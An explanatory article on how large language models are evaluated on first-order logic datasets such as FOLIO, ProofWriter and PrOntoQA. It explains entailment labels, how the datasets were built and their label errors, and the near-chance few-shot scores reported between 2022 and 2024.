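# Few-shot logical reasoning by large language models on first-order logic datasets, and what near-chance scores show

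## What does a first-order logic test ask a language model to do?

First-order logic is a formal language for describing objects, their properties and the relations between them. Mathematicians and computer scientists use it to work out exactly what follows from a set of statements. A first-order logic test gives a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) logic problems written in ordinary English. The model reads a few sentences, called the premises, and then one more, called the conclusion. It has to decide whether, given the premises, the conclusion must be true, must be false, or could be either.

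The best-known first-order logic test for language models is FOLIO, a collection of short stories written by people with training in logic. Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues presented it in *FOLIO* (2022). At the time, the best public language models scored only slightly above chance on part of it after seeing eight solved examples. As of late 2026, the leading models score about 85%.

According to the project's repository, Yale-LILY's *FOLIO*, each item in the dataset contains the premises and conclusion in English, the same sentences as logical formulas, and the official answer. The formulas are included so that a program can check the answer. In the usual test, the model gets only the English.

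### Formulas, entailment and the three labels

The basic parts of a formula are names for objects, such as james, and predicates, which express a property or a relation. Snake(x) means "x is a snake", and Loves(x, y) means "x loves y". Connectives join such formulas into longer ones: ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" (one or both), and → means "if … then". *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) also includes ↔ for "if and only if" and ⊕ for "one or the other but not both" in its grammar. The two quantifiers are ∀x, which means "for every x", and ∃x, which means "there is at least one x such that".

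One of the simplest FOLIO stories has two premises, that no reptile has fur and that all snakes are reptiles. The conclusion is that some snakes have fur. As formulas:

- ∀x (Reptile(x) → ¬HasFur(x))
- ∀x (Snake(x) → Reptile(x))
- Conclusion: ∃x (Snake(x) ∧ HasFur(x))

Any snake is a reptile by the second premise, so it has no fur by the first. Therefore, if both premises are true, there can't be a furry snake.

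That last sentence is the idea of entailment. A situation, in the logician's sense, is a collection of objects together with a decision, for each predicate, about which objects it applies to. It need not resemble the real world. A set of premises P entails a conclusion C, in symbols P ⊨ C, if C is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. The three labels are then:

- True, if P ⊨ C
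- False, if P ⊨ ¬C
- Unknown, if neither holds (some papers write "Uncertain")

A conclusion is False only if the premises rule it out, which is a stronger condition than not following from them. The two are easy to confuse, even for specialists. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) describes a False conclusion as one that doesn't follow from the premises, which taken literally would also cover Unknown conclusions.

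The snake example also shows that the logical answer can differ from the natural one. If the conclusion were "some snakes do not have fur", the correct label would be Unknown, though most people would answer True. "All snakes are reptiles" is true even if no snakes exist, and in that case no furless snake exists either.

One chain of valid steps from the premises is enough to establish True or False, but establishing Unknown requires two situations in which every premise is true, one where the conclusion is true and one where it is false. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always do this for first-order logic in general. Schoelkopf and colleagues kept their stories small and simple enough that their checking program always returns an answer, given enough time and memory.

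Premises that contradict each other entail every conclusion, including both C and ¬C, and none of the labels True, False and Unknown covers that case. LogicNLI, a computer-generated dataset, has a fourth label for it. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) lists the dataset's labels as Entailment, Contradiction, Neutral and Paradox, the first three of which match True, False and Unknown.

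### James and his time management

Schoelkopf and colleagues print a FOLIO story about a man named James that shows a typical harder item. Here are its five premises, lightly reworded, with a formula for each:

1. Some employees who are good at time management do not exercise every week. ∃x (Employee(x) ∧ GoodAtTime(x) ∧ ¬Exercises(x))
2. All employees who are good at time management are efficient in their daily work. ∀x (Employee(x) ∧ GoodAtTime(x) → Efficient(x))
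3. All employees who are efficient in their daily work perform better than others. ∀x (Employee(x) ∧ Efficient(x) → Better(x))
4. All employees who perform better than others have more chances of promotion. ∀x (Employee(x) ∧ Better(x) → MoreChances(x))
5. James does not have more chances of promotion. ¬MoreChances(james)

And the three conclusions:

- A. James exercises every week. Exercises(james)
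- B. James exercises every week and is good at time management. Exercises(james) ∧ GoodAtTime(james)
- C. If James does not perform better than others, he exercises every week and is good at time management. ¬Better(james) → (Exercises(james) ∧ GoodAtTime(james))

Premises 2 to 4 form a chain from good time management to extra chances of promotion. The only fact about James is that he lacks those extra chances, so the reasoning has to work backwards through the chain. Contraposition permits this, because "if P then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q then not P". Suppose for now that James is an employee. Then by premise 4 he does not perform better than others, by premise 3 he is not efficient, and by premise 2 he is not good at time management.

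Conclusion B now falls at once, because one of its two halves is false. Label: False.

Conclusion A is labeled Unknown. Only Premise 1 mentions exercise, and it is about some employee who is good at time management, which James is not. The premises can therefore be true whether he exercises every week or never exercises.

Conclusion C takes more care. An "if … then" formula is false in exactly one case, when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. The chain has already given both. James does not perform better than others, so the "if" part is true, and the "then" part is just conclusion B, which is false. So the premises entail ¬C, and the label is False. (Schoelkopf and colleagues reach the same label, but in their explanation they write at this point that it is "not true that James does not perform better". Read literally, that would make C true. It also contradicts their own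 earlier step, and looks like a slip of the pen.)

This reasoning assumes that James is an employee, which no premise states. Without that assumption, premises 2 to 4 cannot be applied to James. He could be a retired man who exercises every week, manages his time well, does not outperform anybody and has no prospects of promotion. There could also be an employee, Anna, who is good at time management, efficient, better than others and in line for promotion, but never exercises. All five premises would then be true, and so would conclusions B and C, which are officially labelled False. Since B and C are false in other situations, the strict label for both is Unknown.

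The annotators probably never noticed, because the way they write formulas hides the gap. In another story in the paper, also with a James in it, they turned "All employees who schedule a meeting …" into a formula with no Employee predicate. If the only objects under discussion are employees, then James is one automatically, and the False labels are correct. Ordinary readers make the same assumption, but a program that works from the formulas can't. In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate such stories into formulas and passed the result to a solver, a program that determines by rule what formulas entail. Given that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*, the solver returned Uncertain for "Harry gains knowledge", because no formula stated that Harry is a person. According to Brunello and colleagues, about 2% of the items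 in FOLIO's validation set need unstated background knowledge. They also corrected plain label errors in 8.4% of cases.

Two percent is small, but it changes which model looks better on the James story. In a later revision of their paper, Schoelkopf and colleagues show the answers of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019 that they had trained on FOLIO. GPT-4 answered Unknown, Unknown, True, and RoBERTa answered Unknown, False, True. By the official labels, RoBERTa gets two out of three right and GPT-4 gets one. By the strict labels, GPT-4 gets two and RoBERTa gets one.

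### Moths, butterflies and what goes unsaid

A second story in the paper looks much easier. Its premises are that a moth is not a butterfly, that butterflies have thin antennae, that moths emerge from cocoons, that some moths are pests, and that Cerura vinula is a moth. The conclusion that Cerura vinula emerges from cocoons is True and takes one step to derive. Another conclusion, that Cerura vinula is a pest, is Unknown because "some moths" may or may not include it.

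The third conclusion is "Cerura vinula does not have thin antennae", and here the natural answer is wrong. The relevant formulas are:

- ∀x (Moth(x) → ¬Butterfly(x))
- ∀x (Butterfly(x) → ThinAntennae(x))
- Moth(cerura_vinula)

It follows that Cerura vinula is not a butterfly. The premises give no information about the antennae of things that are not butterflies. They all remain true whether Cerura vinula has thin antennae or thick ones, so the label is Unknown.

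True is a tempting wrong answer for three reasons, and GPT-4 and the trained RoBERTa both gave it. First, people often commit the fallacy of denying the antecedent, concluding "not Q" from "if P then Q" and "not P". This looks a lot like the contraposition that solved the James story, which validly goes from "not Q" to "not P". Second, in ordinary conversation, someone who distinguishes moths from butterflies and then mentions that butterflies have thin antennae would normally mean that moths don't. Third, many moths do have feathery antennae, so world knowledge also favors True.

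FOLIO uses an open-world reading of its stories, so whatever the premises leave unsettled is unknown. The mistake is to use a closed-world reading, in which any basic fact that does not follow from the premises counts as false. People often reason this way. If a timetable lists no train at 10:15, they conclude that there isn't one. Databases usually work like this too.

Under a closed-world reading, any statement that does not follow from the premises is false. In the moth story, "Cerura vinula has thin antennae" does not follow, so "Cerura vinula does not have thin antennae" is True, as the two models answered. "Cerura vinula is a pest" becomes False. No statement is Unknown, so a dataset built this way needs only two labels. RuleTaker, an older computer-generated dataset of facts and rules, is closed-world. ProofWriter, a related dataset, has both closed-world and open-world versions, and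 Olausson and colleagues chose the open-world part for their experiments because it best matches FOLIO.

The closed-world assumption suits plain facts and simple rules, but it fails on some first-order premises. If the only premise is that the key is in the drawer or in the coat, neither "the key is in the drawer" nor "the key is in the coat" follows. The closed-world assumption would make both statements false, which contradicts the premise. FOLIO contains many "either … or" sentences, so it could hardly have used that convention.

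A model can therefore lose points on FOLIO by drawing sensible conclusions under the wrong convention. Olausson and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 was asked whether platypuses are reptiles. It correctly wrote that there was "no evidence in the premises" for this, but then concluded that the statement was false.

### Three ways to test a model

Researchers give these problems to a model in three main ways. Two use few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the new problem in the model's input without changing the model itself.

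In direct answering, the model gives its label immediately. The prompt that Olausson and colleagues print starts with a few lines of instructions, which tell the model that this is a first-order logic problem and that it should decide whether the conclusion follows, answering True, False or Uncertain. They then give up to eight solved examples, which they picked by hand from FOLIO's training stories to cover all three labels. Each example has the premises, one per line, then the conclusion, then the label.

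The first example is about a worksheet. Its premises are that everything made of paper is woodware, all woodware is dispensable, all dispensable things are environment-friendly, and environment-friendly things are good and so not bad. The last premise is that a worksheet is either paper or environment-friendly. The statement to judge is that a worksheet is not dispensable. The label is Uncertain because the worksheet may be environment-friendly, and environment-friendly things are not necessarily dispensable. The actual test problem follows the eighth example, in the same layout but with the label left blank. The model continues the text, and the label it writes is its answer.

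The instructions don't define the three labels, distinguish "False" from "does not follow", or mention an open world. The model has to infer all this from eight examples or know it already.

The chain-of-thought version uses the same eight problems but adds a short piece of reasoning between each conclusion and its label. Olausson and colleagues wrote this reasoning by hand. In the worksheet example, it covers two cases, paper and environment-friendly. The second case leaves the matter open, and the reasoning ends with the label. The model imitates this pattern, writing out its own reasoning before it answers. This could matter a good deal for a problem like the James story, because the model can write down "James does not perform better than others" and build on it, instead of having to work through the whole backward chain in the computation that produces a single word.

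Research groups run the test differently. Schoelkopf and colleagues drew five random sets of examples from the training stories and averaged the results, so that the score would not depend on one lucky or unlucky choice. They used eight examples because eight worked slightly better than other numbers, and because no more would fit into the input of text-davinci-002, one of the OpenAI models they tested. Olausson and colleagues used one fixed set, but had the model answer each problem ten times and took the most frequent answer. Bansal and colleagues followed the same procedure as Olausson and colleagues in 2025, including the handwritten chains of reasoning.

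Fine-tuning, the third method, does change the model. Schoelkopf and colleagues took BERT and RoBERTa, which have roughly 110 to 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and added a small component that outputs one of the three labels. They then trained the models on 1,001 labelled FOLIO examples, with another 203 for validation and 226 for the final test. No story appears in more than one part, so the test uses new stories but the same kind of problem. A thousand examples give a model far more opportunity than eight to learn the dataset's conventions, including unwritten ones, such as assuming that people in stories about employees are employees.

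### Two baselines

A score means little without some idea of what a model could get with no reasoning at all. Two yardsticks are in common use.

The chance level is the expected accuracy of guessing uniformly at random. With k labels it is 1/k, even if some labels are more common than others, because each guess has a 1/k probability of matching the correct label. This gives 50% for a two-label test, 33.3% for FOLIO's three labels, and 25% for LogicNLI's four.

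The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. FOLIO's test set has 87 True, 78 False and 61 Unknown conclusions, so a program that prints "True" 226 times scores 87/226, or 38.5%. It can never be lower than the chance level, and the two are equal only when the labels are perfectly balanced, as in the ProofWriter sample that Olausson and colleagues drew, with 120 problems for each label. (Guessing at random in proportion to the label frequencies lands in between. On FOLIO's test set it gives 34.0%.)

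The majority baseline also depends on the set of items. Olausson and colleagues tested on 182 of FOLIO's validation problems after removing 22 with errors, and the most common label among those 182 was Uncertain. A model with a fixed preference for one answer can therefore score higher on one part of the dataset than on another without reasoning differently. On the test set, a score of 37% would be above chance but below what a model could get by answering True to everything.

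## How were the main datasets built?

It is hard to build a first-order logic dataset that has both natural English stories and correct labels. A program that generates formulas and turns them into English with fixed sentence patterns can compute every label, but the stories sound unnatural. People write much more natural stories but make more mistakes in the logic. Programs generated RuleTaker, ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and most of LogicNLI, while people wrote FOLIO.

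### Random rules in template English

RuleTaker is the oldest of these. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, wrote a program that picks a few names and adjectives, such as Bob, Dave, big and green, at random. It combines them into at most 16 facts ("Bob is big") and at most nine rules, each with one or two conditions and a conclusion. Half the stories are about animals instead of people and add verbs such as "chases" and "eats".

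The program then applies the rules to the facts until no new facts follow, and records how many steps it took to derive each new fact. In one story, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, so "Bob is green" has a reasoning depth of 2. A fact that the story states outright has depth 0. Clark and colleagues made five sets of 100,000 questions, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. The program threw away any story that did not reach the depth required for its set.

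Some questions are facts that follow from the story (True) or negations of such facts (False). An equal number are about facts that don't follow. These are False under the closed-world reading, but the program inserts a "not" into half of them, which makes them True. About half of the statements with a "not" are therefore true, so the presence of the word doesn't help predict the answer.

Three sentence patterns turn the formulas into English: "If … then …", "All … people are …" and "… people are …". The whole vocabulary is 101 words. Crowdworkers reworded the sentences for a smaller set, ParaRules, changing "Bob is cold", for example, to "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold".

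RuleTaker uses negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if it can't be proved, so strictly speaking it does not test first-order logic. In first-order logic, adding a premise can never undo a conclusion, but in RuleTaker it can. Clark and colleagues give the example "If my car does not have gas then it is not working". Given only this sentence, their model predicts that the car is not working, because nothing proves that the car has gas. If the premise that the car has gas is added, that conclusion no longer follows.

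Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, repaired some faulty RuleTaker stories and also generated the open-world version, in which "not" is ordinary negation. One of its stories has 20 sentences about a tiger, a lion, a dog and a mouse. The statement to judge is "The lion is not nice", and seven of the sentences matter:

- The tiger chases the lion.
- Anything that chases the lion is big.
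- Anything big visits the dog.
- Anything that chases the lion and visits the dog also chases the dog.
- Anything that chases the dog is not red.
- The lion visits the tiger.
- If the tiger is not red, anything that visits it is not nice.

So the tiger is big, visits the dog, chases the dog and is not red, and therefore the lion is not nice. This proof takes five steps, the greatest depth in the question sets.

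Even the open-world labels differ slightly from those of first-order logic. The same story states that the lion is not big. Anything that chases the lion is big, so the lion does not chase itself. This inference uses contraposition, as in the James story, but ProofWriter's labels come from running the rules only forwards, from conditions to conclusion. Tafjord and colleagues list nine statements as everything that follows from the story, and "the lion does not chase the lion" is not among them. "The lion chases the lion" would therefore count as Unknown, although the premises entail that it is false.

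Wrong labels seem to be rare among the actual questions. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) compares official labels for problems of this type with a solver's answers. About 1% don't match, which the paper attributes to errors in converting the closed-world data.

### More logic, or less

RuleTaker's rules all have the form "if … then". *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) added "or", "if and only if" and "there is someone who". To build LogicNLI, a program picks logical templates at random, fills them with random names and adjectives, and produces rough English sentences. People then correct the grammar, remove ambiguities and vary the wording. The main set has 20,000 items, split evenly among the four labels, and each story has 24 facts and rules. Training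 and test items use different names and adjectives, so a model can't benefit from memorizing which adjectives go with which names.

In one item, Harold is distinct. If at least one person is distinct, then Alan is grieving. Harold is alive if and only if Alan is grieving, and anyone who is alive is neither grieving nor worrisome. It follows that Alan is grieving, so Harold is alive and therefore not grieving. The label for "Harold is grieving" is Contradiction. The adjectives are deliberately combined in odd ways so that models can't rely on common sense.

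Tian and colleagues also restrict the reasoning to what they call "from cause to effect", which has the same consequence as in ProofWriter. A generator that only runs the rules forwards would label "Alan is alive" as Neutral, even though it follows by contraposition that Alan can't be alive, because he is grieving.

PrOntoQA covers much less logic than that, using a single inference rule, modus ponens, which derives "Fae is a carnivore" from "every cat is a carnivore" and "Fae is a cat". To check models' written reasoning step by step, Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, needed problems with one simple proof each.

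Their program first generates a chain of three to ten categories, each contained in the next, and assigns properties to some of them. It then places an individual in one category and moves up the chain for a chosen number of steps. In one example, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, and carnivores are not herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous. A simple grammar translates the logic into English, and the question is about either the conclusion or its negation, chosen at random with equal probability. Since one of the two always follows, there is no Unknown label, and the open-world and closed-world readings give the same answers.

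The categories can be real, deliberately false (a story could say that every cat is a reptile) or invented. If they are real, a model may know the answer without reading the story. The Fae example has another shortcut. Only one premise mentions being herbivorous, and both it and the statement to judge contain "not", so a model can answer by matching words. Saparov and He add distractor sentences to block such shortcuts.

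### FOLIO: random Wikipedia pages and chained syllogisms

Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who made FOLIO, found existing datasets too simple in their logic and too poor in their language. Their annotators were students and researchers who had studied first-order logic and spoke English at or near native level. In about 980 hours of work, the annotators produced 487 sets of premises, each with about three conclusions. FOLIO's first version had 1,435 conclusions, and the current one has 1,430.

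A little over half of the conclusions come from WikiLogic, the freely written part, which had 304 stories in the first version. An annotator clicked Wikipedia's random-page link until a usable topic came up, then invented a story about it and wrote the premises, conclusions, labels and formulas. The moth story is from WikiLogic. In another WikiLogic story, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types listed, so he must be an Ocellated wild turkey.

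Inventing long chains of reasoning from scratch was very slow, so for the other 183 stories, called HybLogic, annotators added content to logical skeletons produced by a program. Each skeleton is a chain of syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All M are P, all S are M, so all S are P". Each of the three sentences in a syllogism takes one of four forms ("all", "no", "some" or "some … are not"), and the terms can be arranged in four ways, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 types.

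Han and colleagues count 24 of the 256 as valid, the traditional number, which assumes that every category has members. In modern first-order logic, only 15 are valid. The step to "some snakes do not have fur" in the snake example is one of the other nine.

The program linked syllogisms by using the conclusion of one as a premise of the next, and mixed in "and", "or" and "if … then". The paper prints one of the resulting templates, and also a story that fits it:

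| Template | Story |
|---|---|
| All M are P | Employees who schedule a meeting with customers appear in the company today |
| All S are M | Everyone who has lunch in the company schedules a meeting with customers |
| Either S or A | Employees have lunch either in the company or at home |
| All A are B | Employees who have lunch at home work remotely |
| All D are B | Employees in other countries work remotely |
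| No C are B | No managers work remotely |
| a is either a C or a P | James is a manager and appears in the company today, or he is and does neither |

The template has two conclusions. One of them, "a is an S" (James has lunch in the company), is labelled Unknown because the premises allow James to be either a manager who has lunch in the company or an ordinary employee who works remotely and has lunch at home.

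The other conclusion is labelled True. In the story it reads: if James is either a manager or in another country, then he either has lunch at home and works remotely, or does neither. There are two cases. If he is a manager, he does not work remotely, so he does not have lunch at home either. If he is in another country, he works remotely, so he is not a manager, and by the last premise he does not appear in the company today. Then he has not scheduled a meeting, so he does not have lunch in the company, and must have it at home. (Once again, James has to be an employee.)

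The last line of the template does not match the story. FOLIO uses "either … or" to mean exactly one of two things, so the template makes James a manager or present in the company, but not both. In the story, he is both or neither. With the template's version, the second conclusion would be Unknown, because James could be a non-manager in another country who has lunch in the company, appears there and works remotely. The story and its label are correct, so the mistake is probably only in the printed template.

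### How FOLIO's labels were checked

The written examples then went through several rounds of review. Specialists in logic compared each formula with its English sentence and added background knowledge the writer had taken for granted, for example that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. They also split up predicates that contained information only in their names, such as PublishedIn1832, which has no logical connection to the year 1832.

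A program then checked the labels using a method called resolution. It adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the premises entail the conclusion and the label is True. If adding the conclusion itself leads to a contradiction, the label is False. If neither does, the label is Unknown.

Language specialists reviewed the English. They changed "Luca is brave and a man" to "Luca is a brave man", removed biased stories and qualified sweeping claims, for example by limiting one story to the science fiction that someone called Dan knows. They sometimes left "or" unchanged where it could mean either "one or both" or "only one", because this kept the sentence natural, and relied on the model to work out which was meant.

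The program can only check the formulas. If a formula does not match its sentence, the label may be right for one and wrong for the other. In one of the paper's stories, the formula next to "All hotpots are spicy" is ∀x (Hotpot(x) → ¬Spicy(x)), which means no hotpot is spicy. The story's first conclusion is that dried Thai chilies are a product of a cupcake bakery. In the English version, this conclusion would make the chilies both spicy and not spicy, so the label, False, is correct. With the printed formula, there is no contradiction, and the label should be Unknown.

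Han and colleagues kept each story within one part of the dataset, but they do not mention doing the same for the templates. A HybLogic story in the test set may therefore use the same template as one in the training set, with different nouns.

### Why a solver can settle these problems

Church and Turing proved that first-order logic as a whole is undecidable. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but if the right answer is Unknown, the search may never end.

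Most of these datasets stay within fragments of the logic where this can't happen. In RuleTaker, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, only the named individuals matter. A solver can replace each rule about "someone" with one copy per name, so four names and eight rules give at most 32 plain "if … then" statements. The solver can then always find an answer, though it may take a long time. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning* shows that checking a set of RuleTaker rules for consistency is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The randomly generated stories are small enough that this doesn't matter.

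LogicNLI and HybLogic templates like the one above use "there is" and "or" more freely, but they need only properties, such as being alive or working remotely, and no relations between things. Logicians call this fragment monadic first-order logic. With k properties there are 2ᵏ kinds of object, so the seven property letters in the James template allow 128 kinds. A situation is defined by which kinds exist and which kind James is, so there are finitely many situations, and a solver could in principle check them all.

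WikiLogic has no such guarantee. Its stories contain relations, such as one thing being located in another, and a single two-place relation is enough to make the logic undecidable in general, so the checking program depends on the stories being small.

### Letting a language model do the writing

Two newer datasets contain text written by language models. For *Multi-LogiEval* (2024), which has about 1,600 items with depths of 1 to 5, a language model wrote a story for each of more than 60 combinations of inference rules. Only part of the dataset is first-order logic. The rest is propositional logic, which has no "every" or "some", and non-monotonic logic, where conclusions hold only by default, as in "birds usually fly".

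For ProverQA, a solver builds the logical problem and determines the label, and a language model writes the text. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) presents this as a way to combine reliable logic with varied English. The dataset has 1,500 problems, split equally among easy, medium and hard, and the hard ones take six to nine steps. According to *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), each problem comes with its reasoning chain in symbols and in English. The older datasets are still in use, and Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, used FOLIO, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA alongside ProverQA.

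| Dataset | Size | Labels | Depth | Language | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | 500,000 | True, False | 0–5 steps | Templates, 101 words | Program |
| ProofWriter | 500,000 per version | True, False; also Unknown in the open-world version | 0–5 steps | Templates, 101 words | Program |
| LogicNLI | 20,000 in the main set | True, False, Unknown, Paradox | Up to 5 steps | Templates with manual revision, 1,077 words | Program and people |
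| PrOntoQA | As many as needed | True, False | Adjustable | Simple grammar | Program |
| FOLIO | 1,430 | True, False, Unknown | 1–8 premises | Natural English, 4,351 words | People, partly over templates |
| Multi-LogiEval | About 1,600 | Yes, No | 1–5 steps | Written by a language model | Rule combinations |
| ProverQA | 1,500 | True, False, Unknown | 1–9 steps | Written by a language model | Solver |

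The depths in the table are not all comparable, because FOLIO's figure is the number of premises a conclusion needs. Two thirds of FOLIO's conclusions need four or more premises, and most HybLogic conclusions need five to eight. Han and colleagues state that RuleTaker and ProofWriter conclusions need at most five premises, but five is their maximum depth in steps. For example, the conclusion about the lion that is not nice has depth 5 but needs seven premises.

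Templates limit vocabulary. FOLIO has about 40 times as many different words as the template-based RuleTaker, even though it is about 350 times smaller. Having a language model write the text makes the language more varied, but it brings back the risk that the sentences don't mean what the formulas mean. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to ProverQA in *QMFOL*. For their own dataset, they had a language model translate each finished story back into formulas, and kept the story only if a solver still arrived at the original label.

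## What were the near-chance results?

The near-chance scores come from experiments published between 2022 and 2024, on models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones. In nearly all of them, the models answered without writing out any reasoning. The best-known score, GPT-3's on FOLIO, was close to chance on only one half of the test set. Some lesser-known scores on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA were close to chance on the whole test.

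### FOLIO in 2022

In the first version of the FOLIO paper, Han and colleagues tested each model by direct answering with eight examples, on all 227 conclusions in the test set. Averaged over five random sets of examples, the results included these:

| Model or baseline | Accuracy on FOLIO |
|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 30.75% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 52.24% |
| Codex | 56.04% |
| Uniform guessing | 33.3% |
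| Always answering True | 38.5% |

OPT-13B, an openly available model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, did slightly worse than guessing. A model can score that low just by favoring the wrong label, since always answering Unknown gets only about 27% right.

The other two models, both from OpenAI, were text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and Codex, trained on program code. Neither was near chance overall. GPT-3 scored 19 points above guessing and 14 points above the majority baseline.

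The phrase "slightly better than random" referred to HybLogic, the part of FOLIO that annotators wrote using logical templates. GPT-3 scored 42.70% there, compared with 61.88% on WikiLogic, the freely written part. The test set had 115 HybLogic conclusions and 112 WikiLogic ones, counts that follow from other percentages in the paper. GPT-3 therefore got about 49 HybLogic conclusions right, compared with 38 expected from random guessing, and about 69 WikiLogic conclusions right, compared with 37. The margin of 11 correct answers on HybLogic is small enough for sampling error to matter.

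The paper also reports two different overall scores for GPT-3, 52.24% in the main results table and 51.10% in the text, a difference of two or three conclusions. The scores on the two halves, weighted by size, average about 52.2%, so the table is probably right.

### Long problems

GPT-3's low score on HybLogic could have several causes, because HybLogic differs from WikiLogic, the other half of FOLIO, in more than one way. Most WikiLogic conclusions need one to five premises, fewer than most HybLogic conclusions need. HybLogic sentences are also longer, averaging 11.5 words compared with 8.5 in WikiLogic.

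In the later version of their paper, Han and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did much better on conclusions that need 0 to 3 premises than on those that need 4 to 7. Since the conclusions that need more premises are mostly in HybLogic, this is largely the same gap rather than a second piece of evidence.

Han and colleagues suggest that HybLogic may be too complex for these models, or that WikiLogic may be easier because people wrote its stories from scratch and the models' training data included texts with similar logical patterns. Comparing WikiLogic and HybLogic conclusions that need the same number of premises could help separate these explanations, but the ranges overlap so little that few test items would be left.

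### Too many answers of True

The results also differ by label. Codex got only 36.91% of the False and Unknown conclusions right. This looks like chance level, but it needs some care, because Codex was much better on the True ones. Its overall score of 56.04% is about 127 correct answers. About 51 of those came from the 139 or so False and Unknown conclusions, which leaves 76 from the 88 or so True ones, or about 86%. (This assumes that both percentages come from the same runs.)

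A model can score high on True conclusions by recognizing them or just by answering True often. A program that ignored the story, answered True 86% of the time and split its other answers evenly between False and Unknown would match Codex's 86% on True conclusions, but it would get only 7% of the False and Unknown ones right. Codex got 37% of those right, so although it leaned heavily towards True, its answers did depend on the story.

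The moth and James stories show the same lean on a small scale. These are the answers that Han and colleagues print in the later version, from GPT-4 with eight examples and from RoBERTa after fine-tuning:

| Conclusion | Official label | GPT-4 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerura vinula emerges from cocoons | True | True | Unknown |
| Cerura vinula does not have thin antennae | Unknown | True | True |
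| Cerura vinula is a pest | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| James exercises every week | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| James exercises every week and is good at time management | False | Unknown | False |
| If James does not perform better than others, he exercises every week and is good at time management | False | True | True |

GPT-4 got three of the six conclusions right and RoBERTa got two. Only one conclusion is labeled True, but each model answered True three times, and GPT-4 never answered False. RoBERTa missed the easiest conclusion, the one about the cocoons. Six answers per model are too few to prove much, and these stories may have been chosen because the models did badly on them.

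Han and colleagues found that both GPT-4 and the fine-tuned RoBERTa answered True more often than either of the other labels, so the tendency to answer True isn't limited to one model or one way of using a model.

### FOLIO in 2024

Han and colleagues published the final version of the paper in November 2024, at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. By then they had tested newer models, some of them also without any solved examples:

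| Model | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | – | 33.6% |
| LLaMA-70B | – | 44.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | – | 49.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4 | 61.3% | 64.2% |

LLaMA-13B, another open model from Meta, scored at chance. It answered 76 of 226 questions correctly, and random guessing would average 75. The larger LLaMA-70B scored 10 points higher but was still only a few points above the majority baseline.

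The eight examples added only five points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and three for GPT-4. GPT-3.5-Turbo with no examples even beat text-davinci-002 with eight. The models evidently had most of the ability they needed for the task before they saw the examples.

Text-davinci-002 scored 49.5% here and 52.24% in the 2022 version. The method was the same, but the dataset had changed slightly and the random examples may have changed too. Differences of two or three points between models therefore mean little. When Han and colleagues shuffled the order of the premises, accuracy changed by only roughly one point in most settings.

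GPT-4's 64.2% was slightly above the 61.8% of human non-experts. The gap between the two halves of FOLIO was still there:

| Model | WikiLogic | HybLogic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), 2022 | 61.88% | 42.70% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.88% | 47.70% |
| GPT-4 | 75.43% | 53.10% |

Han and colleagues still describe GPT-4's 53.1% on HybLogic as "slightly better than random". That score is 20 points above chance, or about 61 correct answers out of 115, compared with 38 expected from guessing. They use almost the same words for LLaMA-13B's 33.6%, which is 0.3 points above chance. The phrase loosely fit GPT-3's results in 2022, but it does not fit GPT-4's. In the abstract, they more cautiously call a subset of FOLIO a challenge for GPT-4.

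GPT-4's whole improvement over Codex came from the False and Unknown conclusions, where a lean towards True lowers the score. It was 17 points better than Codex on these and, if anything, slightly worse on the True ones. GPT-4 got 54.0% of the False and Unknown conclusions right, or 75 out of 139. Its overall score was 145 out of 226, so it must have got 70 of the 87 True ones right, or 80%.

### DeepMind's test of Gopher

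A few months before FOLIO appeared, *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) reported similar results on a wider range of problems. The researchers, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, tested their Gopher language models on 50 tasks involving logical reasoning, giving the models five solved examples each time. In 38 of the tasks, the models had to choose between given answers. On these, the largest model, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6% above chance.

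Creswell and colleagues also showed the models the options alone, without the story or the question, to check that chance accuracy on a task with N options was 1/N. Accuracy differed from 1/N by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so the wording of the options revealed almost nothing about the correct answer.

Scores varied widely between tasks around the average of 13.6%. The models did well on one- or two-step arguments in standard forms, even when these contained negation. They scored close to chance on logic grid puzzles, spotting fallacies and ProofWriter. The tasks also extend beyond first-order logic and include, for example, school physics questions.

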